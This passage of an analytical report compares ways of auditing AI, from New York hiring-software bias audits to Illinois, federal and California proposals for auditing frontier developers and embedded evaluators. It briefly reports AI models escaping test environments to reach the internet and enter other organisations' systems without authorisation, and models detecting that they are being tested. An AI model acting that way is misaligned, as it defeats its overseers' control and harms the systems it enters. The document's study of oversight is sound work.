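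An assigned auditor would still need the vendor's data. Many of the auditors in New York got it through persuasion, which would be harder for an auditor the vendor had not chosen. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a policy report based on the same interviews, recommends that auditing laws set clear procedures for access to data and that regulators be able to demand documents from companies they suspect of breaking the law. Without such powers, assigned auditors might be more independent than those chosen by vendors but have less information.

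Liability would be hard to apply fairly until auditors have agreed on standards. An auditor who accepted a vague risk assessment could reasonably argue that other competent auditors would have done the same. It would make more sense to begin with clear failures, such as certifying a ratio without looking at the data behind it. Auditors might respond to broader liability with disclaimers, as some auditors of online platforms already disclaim any assurance about how the algorithms work.

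Rechecking impact ratios looks like the best place for New York to start. The city could require employers to keep the file behind each published summary, and pay a university to recalculate a random sample. This would expose invented scores, copied tables and arithmetic errors without requiring anyone to agree on what makes a committee effective. If the university also asked employers for their full applicant totals, it could detect missing records too.

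Groves and colleagues would go further and set up an equivalent of the US accounting board for algorithm auditors. The board could settle the dispute over advice and define the qualifications auditors need. But the public would have to trust another organisation, so the board's inspectors should redo some of the calculations themselves instead of only reviewing the auditors' paperwork.

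## Audits of frontier AI developers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write software, plan experiments and carry out long tasks on their own. An auditor of hiring software can count which applicants get through, but auditors of frontier models have few outcome records to analyse because the harms that worry lawmakers most have mostly not happened yet. Illinois's new law and the main federal bill both define a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For instance, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, launch a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

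Frontier AI developers often publish a safety framework, which sets out how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. As with hiring software, outsiders can either verify that the developer followed its framework or test the model.

### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model before release on a set of laboratory-planning tasks that are harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a biological weapon. If the model completes more than 20 per cent of them, the developer will add safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. The latest model scores 12 per cent, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards and claims that the model gives a non-expert no meaningful help with such a weapon.

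An auditor verifying this claim would check whether the developer set the 20 per cent threshold before it saw the score, and whether it tested the released version or an earlier one with less training. The auditor could trace the 12 per cent score to the logs of individual attempts, and interview the person who approved the release to find out whether they could have refused. If the auditor finds no problems, the developer has followed its framework. The auditor has not assessed whether the tasks and threshold were sensible, because both came from the developer.

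An evaluator testing the model might use the same tasks but give it a search engine and ten attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, the model would complete a task at least once in ten tries 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The real increase would be smaller, because the model would fail some tasks however often it tried. Which figure matters is also debatable, because a trained biologist could pick out the one good plan from ten, while a novice who cannot tell it from the nine bad ones may be little better off.

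A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a model fails all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, and a better prompt or a new tool might reveal an ability that the evaluator missed. Models can also detect that they are being tested, as they did in the fairness tests of hiring decisions. No test of the model can establish whether the developer protects it from theft or would have delayed its release if the score had been 25 per cent.

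Neither kind of evidence shows whether 20 per cent was a safe threshold. The American measures of 2026 differ most in whether they require anyone outside the company to answer that question.

### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and have a yearly audit begin on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A developer that qualifies later has 90 days to comply. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

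The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. Levi and colleagues' summary of the signed law matches the engrossed version on the audit dates, the report and publication.

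The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and describes any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real power. This assessment resembles BABL AI's governance criteria for hiring tools. The report must also describe the method and name the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Under the engrossed text, even the state's attorney general is entitled to only a redacted version on request.

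Illinois prescribes the topics that a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. The developer has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and handles risks from its internal use of its models. It then has to follow its framework. In the biological example, the 20 per cent threshold would bind the developer because the developer chose it. The developer could also raise the threshold to 80 per cent the week before a release. As long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days, an auditor would probably have to find that it complied.

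The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for each later one. But punishing companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk" is much harder to break than "We will apply safeguards above 20 per cent." European platforms have a similar incentive to be vague when they write the benchmarks for their own audits.

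The Illinois audit covers outside testing indirectly. If a developer commits in its framework to having independent biologists test each model, the auditor checks that they did. The engrossed text entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which clearly covers documents and test results. It does not mention staff interviews or use of the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the biological test might have to negotiate for access.

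### Licensed verifiers in two federal texts

Two proposals from Congress would go further and have an outsider judge whether the framework is good enough. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would license "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says large developers would have to retain an IVO, which would check twice a year whether the developer obeyed the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would report to CAISI's director and could refer violations to federal and state attorneys general, and it would have to do so if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

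The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models for three years. According to DLA Piper, this could include Illinois's law. If Congress passed the draft before 2028, the first compulsory state audits might never take place. The federal audit duty would also expire after three years.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Obernolte and dated 22 July, divides auditing into two tiers. Under Section 4, a large developer would hire a third party every year to audit whether it had followed its own framework. The wording is close to Illinois's, but the auditor would get access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. The developer could still forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The first audits would be due a year after the bill became law. This tier covers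 developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Section 5 applies to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain an IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether the framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a draft the government had not seen. The duty would begin no earlier than a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence, so the sponsors evidently expect a shortage of IVOs.

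The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. No evaluator can measure such a probability anywhere near precisely enough, so the test is unreliable as an audit criterion, although it addresses the right question.

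Much would therefore depend on the benchmarks, metrics and procedures that each IVO submits for approval when it applies for a licence. Different IVOs could get approval for different methods, and because developers choose their own IVO, a developer could pick the one whose methods are most likely to favour it. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosure of the IVOs' funding, but it does not provide for assigning IVOs to developers.

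An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives IVOs a strong incentive to look hard for problems, but it could also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill gives licensed IVOs almost complete immunity for losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

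An IVO's findings could change after it signed them, unlike a New York certificate. If a new ability or a change to the model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report this. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Developers that broke the rules would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is hundreds of times New York's maximum fines.

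The public would see a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment. Federal officials could review a redaction that seemed too broad and could read the unredacted report on request. No federal audit requirement of this kind appears to be in force yet.

### California starts with the auditors

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate the people who do audits, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for IVOs. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering. (The Coalition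 campaigns for such laws and testified for these two.)

According to both accounts, neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the laws leave open who would pay, what the auditor could see and what the public could read. The criteria do not exist yet. California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but the register could open later and the working groups will need time.

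The register may matter sooner for hiring software than for frontier models. The Coalition describes the ban on unregistered auditing as covering AI audits in general, so firms that do New York bias audits and also have clients in California might have to register and meet standards that New York has never set.

Virginia is at an even earlier stage. It has ordered a study of how the state might license IVOs, and legislators could base a bill on the study in 2027.

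### A voluntary accord and a confidential review

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended). Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

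These layers are sensible and come from ordinary corporate auditing. The accord also calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. An external auditor could examine this risk concretely by inspecting how a company isolates its test environments and then trying to get out of one.

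The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The third layer allows either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could satisfy it with a month of attempted break-ins by specialists or with a consultant's review of its policies.

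Separately, under an executive order of 2 June, federal officials can vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The framework for these reviews is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups urged the president to publish it. A government review could produce better evidence about a biological threat than any private auditor could, because officials can use classified knowledge. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell what a reviewed model has passed or whether it could have failed.

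The table compares the measures that would produce an outside report on a developer.

| Measure | Who audits | Criteria | Access | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | A third party the developer chooses | The law, including the developer's own framework | Necessary materials, unredacted | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 4 | A third party the developer chooses | The developer's own framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
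| FRONTIER Act, Section 5 | A federally licensed IVO the developer chooses | Whether safeguards are adequate, by the IVO's approved methods | Materials, records, staff and systems | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company's controls work | Not specified in published accounts | Presumably the developer | No agreed publication; reports go to the board |

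### Checking paperwork or testing the product

The clearest case against audits like the one in Illinois comes from Fathom, which has spent two years developing the IVO model and wants governments to adopt it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* asks for "Real evaluation, not a transparency audit." Fathom thinks an IVO should examine the models with its own tools and methods, as a crash-tester examines a car, rather than just confirm that developers do what they claim. It would make such examinations compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms.

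Fathom is right that a developer can comply perfectly with a weak framework. But its claim that the Great American AI Act calls for "exactly this" kind of evaluation seems optimistic if the FRONTIER Act indicates what the sponsors want. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access to a developer's systems and directs them to assess its safeguards, but Section 5 does not expressly require them to test any models. An IVO could plausibly get a licence for a plan that relied heavily on reviewing the developer's own test results, though that would depend on the regulations.

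The comparison with crash tests also has limits. A car hits the wall in much the same way every time, and engineers can use decades of accident records to check that the test predicts injuries. Evaluators of biological risk have almost nothing to compare their scores with. Without taking a side between the two methods, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. It is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a model, and experts disagree about the main risks. These difficulties weaken the case for relying on tests alone. They also weaken compliance audits, because a developer's framework usually depends on the same tests.

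The developers accept outside assessment in principle but disagree about how much power it should have. This account of their proposals comes from Fathom, which grades them by how closely they match its own model. Anthropic wrote in June that "self-assessment is not enough". It proposed licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. It also said the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditors, have CAISI set the audit method but not the safety standard, and give the government an advisory role.

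Pooled funding was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. OpenAI's version keeps the arrangement that failed there, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. A developer that already employs large safety teams can meet a demanding standard more cheaply than a newer rival can, and a developer that expects trouble with a release has reason to prefer an auditor that can only advise over one that can block the release.

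In guidance from May, OpenAI also stressed that what a model can do depends on its "harness", meaning the tools, memory and computing budget around it. In the biological example, the same model scored 12 per cent with one attempt and could have scored far higher with ten. A testing standard that does not specify the harness therefore lets the evaluator, or the developer who hires the evaluator, choose the result. This is less of a problem for a compliance audit, because the auditor can at least check whether the developer used the harness it had promised.

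CDT's main concern is that a badly designed assessment system could be worse than none. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which Bogen wrote with two co-authors, warns that assessments could overlook the most important ways harm occurs, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. As an example, it says the scope of New York's hiring law seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

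The frontier laws could repeat that mistake on a larger scale. They concern deaths, weapons and loss of control, so a developer could pass every audit described above while its model marked down job applicants with foreign degrees. If the company advertised a clean report, customers might assume that someone had checked for this too. The FRONTIER Act's near-immunity for IVOs is another example of what CDT fears, since it protects the assessor and gives injured people little in return. Supporters could answer that few firms would take the work if one catastrophe could bankrupt them, and that is probably true of small non-profits.

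Accountants and certifiers worry instead that nobody has agreed what a competent audit of this kind consists of. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a newspaper column reprinted in a magazine for accountants, objects that the state requires an audit and describes "a profession that does not exist". The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning for company accounts but not for frontier models, so in 2028 an auditor could reasonably use the accountants' general assurance standard, a technical evaluator's own protocol or something in between.

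Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint about the White House accord, which does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if buyers insisted on accreditation, but the complaint is factually correct. It also applies to Illinois, which bars financial interests but requires no qualification beyond "demonstrated competence".

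Desai also argues that neither profession is ready to do the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and weigh evidence. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has begun to combine the two in a service it offers with a company called AIUC. The service pairs the accountants' usual report on a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing would address a weakness of annual audits, because companies often update their models. But the service is aimed at AI agents that businesses buy, and an evaluator of catastrophic risks would need much rarer expertise.

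### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have acted before the laws require them to. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

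OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with this kind of access could examine the biological claim by asking the staff who ran the test why they allowed only one attempt, looking for an internal message in which somebody objected, and perhaps repeating the test with a better harness. They might also notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as a change to the model between the test and the release.

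These arrangements resemble audits in that outsiders examine a company's systems and practices, gather their own evidence and report to people who could not have looked for themselves. Unlike a criteria-based audit, however, neither arrangement appears to involve published criteria that the company must meet or a formal opinion such as pass or fail. Readers of a critical report would learn what METR found but would have to decide for themselves whether it was bad enough to matter. An assessor without a checklist can, however, pursue a problem that nobody thought to write into the criteria.

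Scope is the most important limit on audits at OpenAI. If an assessor's agreement covers how the company monitors its models but not how it decides to release them, a favourable report leaves the release decision unexamined. Readers would need to see the agreed scope next to the findings, as they did with ORCAA's review of HireVue. A delayed report could also be less useful, since a warning about a model is worth much more before its release than three months later.

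Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff with bank examiners describes the daily work well but is misleading about power. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. METR does have one advantage, because it can publish its findings, while American bank examiners generally have to keep theirs confidential.

An embedded assessor's report also would not satisfy Illinois's audit requirement by itself. From 2028, the developer will need a third party to assess its internal controls, state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and sign the result. METR could apply what it learns inside Anthropic to that audit, but it would have to do an accountant's work as well as an evaluator's. If its staff had spent two years suggesting improvements to the framework, they would also be judging the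 results of their own advice.

Rechecking audits would be easier here than in New York. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so a government could pay a second team to recheck part of every audit rather than a sample of audits. Finding a second team that is separate from the first would be harder. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a flaw in its methods could go unnoticed at both.
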